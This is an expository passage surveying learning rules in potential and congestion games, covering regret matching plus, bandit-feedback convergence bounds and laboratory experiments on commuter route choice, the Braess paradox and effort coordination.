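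Anagnostides and colleagues also show that simultaneous updates never lower the potential if η is at most 1/L, where L limits how quickly the slope of the potential can change. The players may still barely move for a very long time. With large fixed steps, this guarantee can fail. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues extend the instability on two links to this family and find games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist.

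If players take turns and change strategy only when the change gains them at least ε, the number of rounds has an upper bound that holds for all rules with vanishing regret. Each change raises the potential by at least ε, which limits the number of changes. But the total time elapsed can grow by a factor of order 1/ε between one change and the next, so the bound is exponential in 1/ε².

### Rules that respond to current payoffs

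Gradient rules don't keep running totals of payoffs. After each round, the player adds η times each action's current payoff to its probability and then moves to the nearest valid mixed strategy. An action that has done badly for a thousand rounds has a probability of zero, but its accumulated losses don't slow its recovery. If the payoffs in the last example are reversed and η is 0.1, the second action gains 5 percentage points per round, so the player switches completely within 20 rounds.

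Mirror descent generalises this. Each player weighs the current payoffs against a penalty for moving away from the current strategy, with distance measured by the regulariser. With a step size η of at most 1/L, each round raises the potential by at least the squared distance moved divided by 2η. Since the potential is bounded, the players must move by less than ε in some round within the first order 1/ε² rounds. If the regulariser is smooth, no player can then gain more than a constant times ε by changing strategy alone. The entropy penalty is not smooth, because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Mirror descent with this penalty and a fixed step is again exponential weights, which stores past losses as tiny probabilities.

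These polynomial bounds do not conflict with the hardness of finding exact mixed equilibria, for which ε would have to be exponentially small.

Exponential weights can converge quickly when there is a continuum of drivers and delays never fall with traffic. The potential is then convex, so its average value over time exceeds the minimum by no more than the drivers' regret per day. Chen and Lu prove that mirror descent converges quickly in such games if delays have bounded slopes and drivers learn the delay on every path. Drivers can use different step sizes. Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Fast Routing under Uncertainty*, report that the distance from equilibrium under exponential weights shrinks like 1/√T over T days, even if delays fluctuate at random. Without fluctuations, the distance shrinks like 1/T² under accelerated methods. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of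 0.01 takes 10,000 days at the 1/√T rate and 10 days at the 1/T² rate.

### Regret matching and regret matching plus

Regret matching has no step size. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much better or worse that action would have done than the strategy actually played. The player then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule can need m^Ω(m) rounds to come close to equilibrium on another version of the spiral, whether the two players update simultaneously or in turn.

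If an action's payoff is 1 lower than the current strategy's for a thousand rounds, its total falls 1,000 behind. Even if its payoff is 1 higher from then on, the player does not use it at all for another thousand rounds. The player's regret remains small throughout because it is calculated from total payoffs over the whole history. In these games, the frequencies of play come within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, but the players need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε to reach an ε-equilibrium.

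Regret matching plus differs only in that the player resets a total to zero whenever it falls below zero. The action in the example would then get a positive probability after a single good round.

The 2025 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues proves that this change is enough for a polynomial bound. When a player updates alone, the potential rises by at least the square of what the player could have gained, divided by the sum of the player's totals. If payoffs vary by at most 1, that sum is at most m√T after T rounds. So if somebody can gain more than ε in every round, the potential rises by at least ε²√T/m over T rounds. The rise cannot exceed D, the difference between the highest and lowest potential, so T is at most m²D²/ε⁴.

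Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, found that the totals do not grow like √T when players take turns. Each update lengthens the vector of totals by at most √(m − 1) times the resulting rise in the potential. The potential can rise by at most D overall, so a player whose totals start at zero never has a regret above √(m − 1)D. With m = 10 actions and D = 1, that limit is 3. If players update only when they can gain more than ε, the bound on the number of rounds for ε = 0.1 falls from about a million to about 950.

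| How players update | Rounds, 2025 result | Rounds, 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| In turn, only if they can gain more than ε | order 1/ε⁴ | order 1/ε² |
| In turn, always | order 1/ε⁴ | order 1/ε², with a constant that depends on the path of play |
| All at once, in a symmetric game with equal starting strategies | order 1/ε⁴ | order 1/ε² |
| All at once in any potential game, only if they can gain more than ε, with totals that start at zero | order 1/ε⁸ | no new bound |

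These results assume full feedback and an exact potential. But players who start with totals of zero and always update in turn also converge in games with a weighted potential, because multiplying a player's payoffs by a constant multiplies all their totals by the same constant and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

The 101 commuters on two identical links fit the third row of the table. Suppose they all use regret matching plus, starting with totals of zero and a 51% probability of taking link A. At first they overreact even more than under exponential weights with a step of 0.1, and their probability of taking A goes from 51% to 0% and then to 99%. These swings raise both links' totals to almost 100, so later delays change the probabilities much less. The probability is 50.3% on the fourth day and 50.1% on the fifth, and from then on its distance from an even split roughly halves every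 day.

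## Commuters who observe only the roads they use

Without a traffic service, a commuter sees only the delays on the roads they used (semi-bandit feedback) or only the total travel time (bandit feedback). A commuter who gives up a road won't find out if it becomes faster, so they must sometimes try roads that look bad. There may also be too many routes to try. If a trip has 20 stages with two parallel roads each, the 40 roads form 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. Trying one a day would take almost 2,900 years.

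### Estimating delays on roads not taken

The rules in the previous section require a delay for every option in every round. A commuter who observes only the road they took can estimate these delays by importance weighting. They divide the observed delay by their probability of taking that road, and enter zero for the other road.

Suppose the north road takes 30 minutes and the south road 20, and a commuter takes the north road with probability 0.2. On days when they go north, they enter 30/0.2 = 150 for the north road and 0 for the south road. On the other days, they enter 0 for the north road and 20/0.8 = 25 for the south road. The average entry is 0.2 × 150 = 30 for the north road and 0.8 × 25 = 20 for the south road, so both estimates are correct on average.

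But these estimates are noisy, and the north road's has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. If the commuter went north with probability 0.01, the entry would be 3,000 once in a hundred days and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of almost 300 minutes. Learning rules therefore usually keep every probability above some minimum. Raising that minimum makes the estimates more reliable but sends commuters down slow roads more often.

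### Convergence without a time limit

In *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (2017), Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos combine importance weighting with exponential weights. Each player picks an action uniformly at random in a fraction ε of rounds. In the other rounds, players follow exponential weights, using importance-weighted estimates in place of the payoffs they did not see.

Cohen and colleagues prove convergence for generic potential games, in which small changes to the payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. If the exploration parameter ε is fixed and the step size in round t is proportional to 1/t^β, with β above 0 and at most 1, the strategies converge with probability one to an approximate equilibrium. The error goes to zero as ε does. To reach an exact equilibrium, players must also reduce ε over time. The strategies then converge to a Nash equilibrium with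 probability one if β is above 1/2 and ε falls slowly enough, relative to the step size, to limit the noise.

This is last-iterate convergence, and players need to know only their own actions and payoffs. By contrast, under the trial-and-error rules for links with user-specific delays, players keep leaving equilibrium. But the theorem does not bound how long convergence takes, and the spiral games in the previous section show that exponential weights can be exponentially slow even with full feedback.

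The rule also treats every route as a separate action, so a commuter in the network with 20 stages would have to keep a million scores. If they explored in 10% of rounds, their chance of taking a particular route in any given round might be only about one in ten million, and the estimate for that route would be almost useless.

### Why strict equilibria are stable and mixed ones are not

Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) study this question for the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family in any finite game. They call an equilibrium stochastically asymptotically stable if players who start close enough to it stay close and converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to one. They prove that an equilibrium has this property if and only if it is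 strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Every strict equilibrium is pure, so no mixed equilibrium is stable in this sense.

The result holds with full feedback, and with bandit feedback if the step size and the exploration rate shrink at suitable rates. For example, the step size can fall slightly faster than t^(−2/3) and the exploration rate slightly faster than t^(−1/3).

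Near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action has a higher payoff than any alternative by at least some fixed margin. Its lead in total estimated payoff therefore tends to grow without limit, while the shrinking steps keep the accumulated noise small. Convergence is not certain, because a few misleading payoffs early on can move the players away from the equilibrium.

Near a mixed equilibrium, noise in the travel-time estimates moves the players even though they have nothing to gain. Suppose two roads both take 20 minutes and a commuter takes each with probability 1/2. Each day, the commuter estimates 40 minutes for the road they took and 0 for the other. Under exponential weights with step size η, the log-odds change by 40η in favour of the road they did not take. These jumps prevent the players from staying arbitrarily close to the mixed equilibrium. In potential games, the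 disturbances also tend to grow, as they did for commuters with slightly different preferences in the previous section.

The theorem is local, so it does not guarantee that players ever come near a strict equilibrium. Instability in this sense also does not prevent strategies from eventually converging to a mixed equilibrium under some other rule, even if early jumps take them far from it.

### One probability per road

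A commuter's expected delay is the sum, over all roads, of the road's expected delay times the probability that the commuter uses it. Because everyone draws a route independently, the commuter affects the others only through the probability of using each road. The commuter can therefore store one probability per road instead of one per route.

The probabilities of the roads leaving the starting point must add up to one. At every junction between the start and the destination, the probabilities of the incoming roads must add up to the same total as those of the outgoing roads. In the network with 20 stages, 40 road probabilities replace about a million route probabilities.

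To make a trip, the commuter has to turn these numbers back into a random choice of route. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method for networks without directed cycles. Suppose a trip has two stages, and the commuter should take road A with probability 0.7 or B with 0.3 in the first, then C with probability 0.6 or D with 0.4 in the second.

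1. The smallest probability is B's. The commuter picks a route that uses B, such as BC, gives it probability 0.3 and subtracts 0.3 from both roads. This leaves 0.7 for A, 0.3 for C and 0.4 for D.
2. The smallest remaining probability is C's, so AC gets 0.3. This leaves 0.4 each for A and D.
3. AD gets the remaining 0.4.

Each step uses up at least one road, so the number of routes in the mixture never exceeds the number of roads.

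Importance weighting also works better on roads than on routes. Each road belongs to half of the million routes, so a commuter who picks a route uniformly at random in 10% of rounds uses each road with a probability of at least 5% per round. Each trip reveals the delays on 20 roads.

### Polynomial bounds

In this part, n is the number of players and m is the number of roads. The gap in a round is the most any single player could save, in expectation, by changing strategy. A profile with a gap of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium, usually a mixed one.

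*Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gave the first learning rules that work without a coordinator and need a number of rounds that does not depend on the number of routes. Each player keeps the same strategy for many rounds and uses regression to estimate how much each road contributes to the payoff. The player then shifts the strategy slightly towards the route with the best estimate and mixes in some exploration. Under bandit feedback, the player explores routes with probabilities that minimise the largest variance of any route's estimate. By a classical theorem on the design of experiments, this minimum depends on the number of roads, not the number of routes.

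The average gap over T rounds falls like T^(−1/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the players need n¹²m⁹/ε⁶ rounds with semi-bandit feedback and n¹²m¹²/ε⁶ with bandit feedback to bring it down to ε. At least one round then has a gap of at most ε, but the players don't know which one. If they pick a round at random, its expected gap is also at most ε, though the gap in the last round could still be larger than ε.

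The number of rounds is polynomial, but each player must still do calculations for every route, which can take exponential time. The rule also gives no guarantee about a player's regret if the other players don't follow it.

Panageas and colleagues solve both problems for semi-bandit feedback. Each player stores one probability per road and estimates each road's delay by importance weighting. After every round, the player multiplies the estimates by a small step size, subtracts them from the probabilities, and moves to the nearest consistent set of probabilities that gives every useful road at least a minimum probability. As the round number t grows, the minimum shrinks like t^(−1/5) and the step size like t^(−3/5).

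On average, these estimates equal the slopes of the expected Rosenthal potential. Players who look only at their own delays therefore jointly perform noisy gradient descent on this potential. The descent may not reach the lowest point, but wherever it nearly stops, the players are close to an equilibrium.

If the players know n and m and tune the rule accordingly, on the order of n^6.5 m⁷/ε⁵ rounds are enough to bring the average gap to at most ε. If they don't know n and m, the bound rises to the order of n^7.5 m^12.5/ε⁵. Each player's regret after T rounds is at most on the order of m²T^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the others do. Panageas and colleagues also show that when the average gap is at most ε, there is a 90% probability that 90% of the rounds have a gap of at most 100ε.

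For 10 players, 20 roads and ε = 0.1, the formulas for semi-bandit feedback give about 5 × 10²⁹ rounds for the first rule and 4 × 10²⁰ for the second. Both are far more rounds than any commuter could play, so the bounds mainly show that learning time does not grow exponentially with the size of the network. Actual learning may be much faster. Panageas and colleagues simulated two players on a chain of 19 nodes with two roads between neighbouring nodes. The possible gain from deviating, measured at the players' average strategies, fell roughly as t^(−1/2), faster than the t^(−1/5) the theorem guarantees. The strategies in the last round were also close to an equilibrium.

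A coordinator could greatly reduce the number of rounds. Cui and colleagues consider a navigation service that observes every player's feedback and assigns their routes. The service computes an equilibrium using optimistic estimates, which treat roads with little data as better than the data so far suggest. With semi-bandit feedback, it needs on the order of nm²/ε² rounds, or 400,000 in the same example.

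### When commuters know only the total

Under bandit feedback, commuters cannot always separate the delays on individual roads. In the example with two stages, if both roads in the first stage took a minute longer and both roads in the second stage a minute less, every trip would take the same time as before. But commuters only need to compare whole routes. If AC takes 30 minutes, AD 34 and BC 27, then BD must take 34 + 27 − 30 = 31 minutes, even if the commuter has never tried it.

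AC, AD and BC form a barycentric spanner, a small set of routes from which one can calculate all others using coefficients between −1 and 1. Larger coefficients would magnify errors in the estimates. In the network with 20 stages, 21 well-chosen routes are enough.

*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with gradient descent. Each player's strategy always gives some minimum weight to the routes in a spanner, so the player keeps learning about all routes. The average gap is at most ε after a number of rounds proportional to n^13.5/ε⁵ times a fixed power of m. A player's regret is of order m^2.8 T^(4/5), whatever the others do. For networks without directed cycles, Dadi and colleagues show how to find a spanner and carry out each update in polynomial time.

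Other bandit rules have lower regret, of order m^1.5 √T. But vanishing regret alone leads only to coarse correlated equilibria. Nobody had shown that players who all use such a rule converge to a Nash equilibrium of a congestion game. Dadi and colleagues avoid the penalty functions used to prove the lowest regret bounds because these functions grow without limit near the edge of the strategy space, which slows convergence to equilibrium.

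### A bound for the last round

Michou and colleagues bound the expected gap in every round, including the last. They assume that all players have the same set of routes and that each additional user strictly increases a road's delay. They target the symmetric equilibrium, in which every player has the same probability of using any given road. Under these assumptions, exactly one set of road probabilities gives such an equilibrium, and it is usually mixed.

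Ordinary gradient descent on the potential may lead away from a symmetric equilibrium. Suppose two commuters choose between links A and B, and the delay on each link equals its number of users. If the commuters take A with probabilities 1/2 + d and 1/2 − d, the expected potential is 2.5 − 2d². It is highest at the symmetric equilibrium, where d = 0, and falls to 2 at the two pure equilibria, where the commuters use different links. If both commuters take A with the same probability p, the expected potential is 3 − 2p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/2. Gradient descent therefore approaches the symmetric equilibrium when the two probabilities are exactly equal, but any difference between them tends to grow.

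Michou and colleagues add a consensus penalty equal to ρ/2 times the sum of the squared distances between each player's road probabilities and the average across players. In the example, the penalty is 2ρd², so the potential plus the penalty is 2.5 + 2(ρ − 1)d². If ρ is above 1, this sum is lowest at d = 0. The penalty is zero when all players agree, so it does not move the symmetric equilibrium.

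In general, let δ and Δ be the smallest and largest increases in a road's delay when one more player joins. The potential plus the penalty is strongly convex if

ρ > δ + n(Δ − δ)/2

for every road. The symmetric equilibrium is then its only minimum. For three drivers on the earlier road that takes 5, 7 or 12 minutes, the increases are 2 and 5, so ρ must be above 6.5.

The penalty thus steers players away from pure equilibria unless the symmetric equilibrium is pure. In the example, this makes both commuters worse off, because each has a delay of 1 in either pure equilibrium and an average delay of 1.5 in the mixed one.

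To follow the penalty's slope, a player must know how far their own probabilities are from the average. They can estimate this from the number of users on the roads they take. Suppose a commuter uses a road with probability 0.2 and each of ten others uses it with probability 0.5. On days when the commuter uses the road, they count the others there, divide by 0.2 and record the result. On other days they record 0. The count averages 5, so the recorded number averages 25 on the days they use the road and 5 over all days. Adding the commuter's own 0.2 and dividing by 11 gives the true average probability, about 0.47. The players don't have to tell each other their strategies, but they need to observe loads as well as delays, or know the delay functions well enough to work out the loads. They also need to know n and enough about the delays to choose ρ and the step size.

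The step size shrinks like 1/t and the exploration rate like t^(−1/3). From any starting strategies, the expected gap in round t is at most a constant times t^(−1/3), and the strategies converge to the symmetric equilibrium with probability one. The constant is polynomial in the number of players and roads and does not depend on the number of routes. Ignoring constants, this bound guarantees an expected gap of 0.01 after a million rounds, while Panageas and colleagues' bound guarantees an average gap of 0.01 after 10¹⁰ rounds.

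The exponent is the best possible for this exploration schedule. Suppose two players choose between link A, where the delay in minutes equals the number of users, and link B, where it is 3 minutes more. Both should always take A, but they keep exploring B, so the gap cannot fall faster than t^(−1/3).

This convergence is compatible with Giannou and colleagues' result. Early steps can still move the players far from the mixed equilibrium, but the penalty brings them back. The penalty also means that players no longer respond only to their own delays. If one of the two commuters always takes A, the other should always take B. But under this rule the other still takes A with a long-run probability of 1 − 1/ρ (half the time if ρ = 2), so that commuter's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Michou and colleagues suggest that players monitor their regret and permanently drop the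 penalty if their regret grows too large.

### Roads whose condition changes

So far, a road's delay has depended only on how many players use it that day. Cui and colleagues define independent Markov congestion games, in which each road also has a state, such as clear or blocked by an accident. The road's state and number of users determine both its delay and the probabilities of its next state. Heavy traffic today may therefore cause an accident that slows the road's users tomorrow. Given the current state and number of users of every road, the roads change state independently of one another.

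If 20 roads can each be clear or blocked, the network has about a million possible states. Cui and colleagues give a centralised method whose average gap falls like T^(−1/2) and depends only polynomially on the number of states per road. But the method needs a coordinator, returns the roads to the same starting state after a fixed number of rounds, and repeatedly computes an equilibrium of a large game.

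*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) removes these requirements. Players see the current state and their own costs, and give less weight to later costs. The games have only an approximate potential, like the asymmetric effort games. In one version, players hold their strategies fixed while they collect data, and the average gap falls like T^(−1/4). In the other, they receive a single cost per round and immediately adjust their strategy for the current state. The average gap then falls like T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 181 times as many rounds.

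Both bounds hold with high probability, but they include terms that do not shrink with time. These terms depend on the error in the potential, any bias in the cost estimates, and how strongly one player's action can affect the next state. So if a single driver can easily cause a blockage, players may remain far from equilibrium however long they learn.

### Guarantees compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. All the results with a rate concern ε-equilibria that may be mixed.

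| Result | What players observe | Rounds to reach a gap of ε | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | own payoff | no bound | last round, in generic potential games |
| Giannou and colleagues | own payoff | no bound | last round, if play starts near a strict equilibrium |
| Cui and colleagues, no coordinator | delay on each road used | n¹²m⁹/ε⁶ | average, and so the best round |
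| Cui and colleagues, no coordinator | total delay | n¹²m¹²/ε⁶ | average, and so the best round |
| Panageas and colleagues | delay on each road used | n^6.5 m⁷/ε⁵ | average, and so the best round |
| Dadi and colleagues | total delay | n^13.5/ε⁵ times a power of m | average, and so the best round |
| Michou and colleagues | delay and load on each road used | 1/ε³ times a polynomial in n and m | every round, for the symmetric equilibrium |
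| Etesami, strategies fixed while sampling | own cost and the current state | 1/ε⁴, plus an error that remains | average |
| Etesami, update after every round | own cost and the current state | 1/ε^7.5, plus an error that remains | average |

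## People choosing routes and conventions in the laboratory

Human commuters may not follow any of the learning rules described so far. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) observed people playing a small congestion game. In each of twelve sessions, 18 students each chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2k units of time on the main road and 12 + 3k on the side road, where k was the number of students using that road. Each trip earned a student 40 points minus the travel time, and points counted towards a cash payment.

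With 12 students on the main road and 6 on the side road, both roads take 30. A student who switched alone to the side road would take 33, and one who switched alone to the main road would take 32, so this split is a pure equilibrium. Any six of the 18 students can take the side road, so there are 18,564 pure equilibria, all with the same value of Rosenthal's potential.

In six sessions, students learned only their own travel time, which is bandit feedback. In the other six, they also saw the time on the other road. This is slightly less than full feedback, because the time shown left out the 2 or 3 units a student would have added by taking that road.

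| | Pure equilibrium | Symmetric mixed equilibrium | Students who saw their own time | Students who saw both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 6 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 0 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Students who changed road, per round | 0 | 7.8 | 4.82 | 4.27 |

The averages are very close to those in a pure equilibrium, but no group settled into one, and the number of students on the side road fluctuated until the end of every session. The mixed equilibrium, in which each student takes the main road with probability 0.68, does not fit either, because it predicts 72% more road changes than the students made. Selten and colleagues conclude that fluctuation around a pure equilibrium describes the data much better than the mixed equilibrium does.

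### Why the average can be right while people keep switching

If seven students use the side road, it takes 33 and the main road takes 28, so students have a reason to leave the side road. If five use it, it takes 27 and the main road takes 32, so students have a reason to join it. These incentives keep the average number on the side road near six.

But to reach an equilibrium from seven, exactly one of the seven must move, and they cannot agree on who. If each moves with probability 1/7 and everyone else stays, the chance that exactly one moves is only 40%. Staying at an equilibrium then requires all 18 students to keep their roads. On average, a student switched in about a quarter of rounds. If all 18 switched independently at that rate, they would all stay put in only about one round in 180.

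The fluctuations lengthened the average trip. When s students take the side road, the total travel time is 756 − 66s + 5s², which is 540 in equilibrium. If s averages 6, the average total exceeds 540 by five times the variance of s. The observed fluctuations therefore added about 0.9 units to the average trip for students who saw only their own time and 0.8 for those who saw the times on both roads, or roughly 3%.

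In every session, students who switched more tended to earn less. Selten and colleagues infer from this that attempts to gain by switching failed on average. But slow trips may have caused people to switch, so the correlation does not prove that switching lowered their earnings.

Students also reacted to slow trips in opposite ways. About 44% clearly tended to change roads after a payoff below the equilibrium level of 10 and to stay after a higher one. Another 14% clearly did the reverse, which makes sense if they expected others to crowd onto whichever road had been fast. The remaining 42% showed a weak tendency or none.

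A simple reinforcement rule can produce similar behaviour. Selten and colleagues simulated players who choose among four strategies: take the main road, take the side road, change roads after a bad payoff, and change roads after a good one. Players use each strategy with probability proportional to its initial score plus the payoffs it has earned. The simulated averages of six statistics, including the number of road changes, all fell within the range observed in the twelve sessions. But only one of the 12,100 combinations of initial scores they tried achieved this, so the match doesn't show that people use the rule.

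### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968, Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver slower in equilibrium. Suppose 18 drivers go from a start to an end through junction A or junction B. The travel time on the road to A and on the road from B is 10 times the number of drivers using that road, and the travel time on each of the other two roads is always 210. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and each driver's travel time is 90 + 210 = 300. If a link with zero travel time is added from A to B, drivers can use both congested roads. Each of these takes at most 180, which is less than 210, so this route is fastest whatever the others do. When everyone takes it, each driver's travel time is 360. Rosenthal's potential falls from 4,680 to 3,420, while the drivers' total travel time rises from 5,400 to 6,480.

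In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) had people play each of these two networks for 40 rounds. In the network with the added link, players converged to the equilibrium routes even though their earnings fell sharply. They converged slowly, although the new route was always the best one.

Gisches and Rapoport (2012), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, tested a larger network in which the best route depends on what others do. It has four separate routes, two that cost 130 plus 20 per user and two that cost 130 plus 10 per user. In equilibrium, 3 drivers take each of the first two routes and 6 take each of the others, and everyone pays 190. Adding two free links creates two new routes that avoid the fixed costs of 130. One new route combines the two roads that cost 20 per user, and the other combines the two that cost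 10 per user. In the new equilibrium, 6 drivers take the first and 12 take the second, and everyone pays 240.

Ten groups of 18 students played the network with the added links for 60 rounds and then the original network for another 60. They knew all the cost functions and received 290 points minus their cost in each round. Five groups saw everyone's route choices and payoffs after each round. In the other five, players saw only their own payoff and the number of users on their own route.

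| | Equilibrium | Groups that saw all routes | Groups that saw their own route |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original network, all 60 rounds** | | | |
| Users of the two routes with 20 per user | 6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Users of the two routes with 10 per user | 12 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| **Added links, last 10 rounds** | | | |
| Users of the new route with 20 per user on each road | 6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Users of the new route with 10 per user on each road | 12 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
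| Users of the four old routes | 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| **Average payoff, last 10 rounds** | | | |
| Original network | 100 | 90.6 | 95.2 |
| Added links | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |

The added links thus cost players about 40% of their earnings. All groups played the network with the links first, but Gisches and Rapoport report that the order made no significant difference in the earlier experiment.

Individual behaviour again varied much more than the averages. In one group, one player never changed route within either network, while four others switched in almost every round.

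These players earned less when they had more feedback. Groups that saw only their own routes earned 11.3% more in the network with the added links, partly because they approached the bad equilibrium more slowly. They also earned 2.8% more in the original network, where the equilibrium is the best possible outcome. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, however, students who saw both travel times earned slightly more than those who saw only their own.

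### Groups that depend on their weakest member

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied a different kind of coordination in 1990. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes their design. Each of 14 to 16 people chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6.

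Every profile in which all players choose the same effort is a pure equilibrium. Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1.

The game has the exact potential

P = 0.2 × (lowest effort) − 0.1 × (sum of all efforts).

If all n players choose the same effort e, the potential P is (0.2 − 0.1n)e. For 15 players, P is −1.3e, which is highest at the lowest effort. For two players, P is zero at every common effort, so all the pure equilibria have the same potential. If effort costs nothing, P is 0.2e, which is highest when everyone chooses 7.

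| Who played | Effort with the highest potential | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 people, costly effort | 1 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| The same large groups, free effort | 7 | 96% reached effort 7 by the fifth round |
| The same large groups, costly effort again | 1 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner each round, costly effort | all tie | no clear trend |
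| Fixed pairs, costly effort | all tie | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

Monderer and Shapley observed that the potential's maximiser matched the outcomes of these experiments. They offered no explanation and cautioned that the match might be a coincidence.

There are reasons for that caution. The potential does not explain why fixed pairs would favour the highest effort. Crawford suggests that these players, unlike the others, chose their efforts partly to influence their partner's later choices. Log-linear learning favours the potential's maximiser only in the long run, and these groups played for at most ten rounds per treatment.

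Uncertainty about what other people will do is a more direct explanation. Suppose a player and everyone else in the group must each choose effort 7 or effort 1. Effort 7 pays $1.30 if all the others choose it and $0.10 otherwise, while effort 1 always pays $0.70. Effort 7 therefore pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose it is above 50%. If each of the others independently has a 90% chance of choosing 7, the chance that they all do is 90% with one partner but only 23% with 14.

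Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, turns this idea into a learning model. After each round, players move towards the effort that would have been best, with random shocks that shrink as they learn to predict each other. If 15 players' efforts are normally distributed around a common average, the lowest is typically about 1.7 standard deviations below it. Players then move towards this lower effort, and new shocks push the minimum lower still. Once the shocks die out, the group's effort stays at the level it has reached.

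When players are paired at random, one more unit of effort costs $0.10 and earns $0.20 if the partner's effort is at least as high as the new level, so raising effort is profitable when more than half of the possible partners are at or above that level. Players therefore aim for the median effort instead of the minimum, and random shocks do not systematically lower the median.

In a later experiment, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil paid groups of nine according to the median effort and how close each player was to it. In every group, play converged to the median effort of the first round, with a few minor exceptions. In the main version, payoffs were

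0.1M − 0.05(M − own effort)² + 0.6,

where M is the median. This game has no exact potential. For example, suppose three players choose 1, three choose 7 and one chooses 4. If the eighth player switches from 3 to 5, the ninth from 1 to 7, and then each switches back in the same order, their gains add up to $0.40 instead of zero. These groups therefore learned a pure equilibrium without an exact potential, and their first choices determined which one.

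A small addition to the game can also change which equilibrium players reach. When 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the median game, all eight groups converged to the highest effort within three to five rounds. Without the auction, all six groups had ended at less efficient equilibria. Crawford notes that a high price can signal that the winners expect high efforts from each other.

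### Whether costly mistakes are rarer

In log-linear learning, people usually make best replies, and they are less likely to make a mistake when it would reduce their payoff more. Mäs and Nax (2016) tested this assumption in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, using an experiment in which people played coordination games on networks. In the experiment, 96% of decisions were best replies to the current situation, and deviations were rarer when they meant a larger loss of payoff.

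The fall in error rates as mistakes lose people more supports log-linear learning over models in which people err at a fixed rate. If people make one mistake 4% of the time, a fixed rate implies the same 4% for a mistake that loses them twice as much, while the log-linear formula predicts about 0.17%. But a falling error rate does not show that the formula is exactly right. Mäs and Nax also found that people's deviations depended on the payoffs they had received, in a way that resembled trial and error, and that some people deviated more than others. If players have different values of β, the long-run distribution is generally no longer proportional to exp(βP), for the same reason that this formula fails with a weighted potential.

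Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found a different pattern in a large population whose two groups preferred different equilibria. Most choices were again best replies, but the chance of a deviation depended on the payoff from the best reply, not the payoff from the deviation. Under log-linear learning, it would depend on the difference between the two. Deviations also became less common over time. If deviations fade quickly enough, a population can stay with an early convention instead of reaching the one with the highest potential.

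The context can affect error rates too. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) found that people coordinated more often when the experimenters drew payoffs from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variation in behaviour to cognitive noise, meaning imprecision in how people process payoffs. Their games did not involve a network, but the result suggests that a β estimated in one setting may not apply in another.

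Small differences in behaviour can also change the effect of a network's shape. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) compared a random network with one made up of tightly linked groups. Simulated players reached the efficient outcome more often in the tightly linked groups, but human players did not. The human players did not simply make best replies, and the simulations matched the experiment only after the researchers gave the simulated players the rule that people had used.

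### From small groups to large networks

Traffic in a large network could be much steadier than in these experiments even if people switched routes just as often. If 18 commuters each independently take the side road with probability 0.32, the standard deviation of the number on that road is 11% of all commuters. For 18,000 commuters, it is about 0.35%. Fluctuations do not shrink this way if many people react alike to the same traffic report, as the commuters who used exponential weights did. Experiments with groups of 18 cannot show which effect would dominate among thousands of drivers.

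A large group can mostly follow one convention and still rarely be at an exact equilibrium, as in the stag hunt on a ring of 100 players. If 96% of decisions are best replies and errors are independent, everyone in a group of 18 makes a best reply in 48% of rounds, but everyone in a group of 100 does so in fewer than 2%.

The experiments were also short, since two hundred rounds correspond to less than a year of commuting. In all six sessions where students saw both travel times, the number of road changes trended downwards, so those groups might have settled eventually. The persistent switching therefore rules out fast convergence under these conditions, but not convergence after thousands of trips.

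The feedback in these experiments was simpler than in a real road network. A student who saw only one of two travel times was missing only one number, and players in the Braess experiments knew every cost function and had at most six routes. A city driver may have millions of possible routes and no formula for their delays. The experiments do not show whether people can learn good routes in a city by trying them, or how often they would have to explore.
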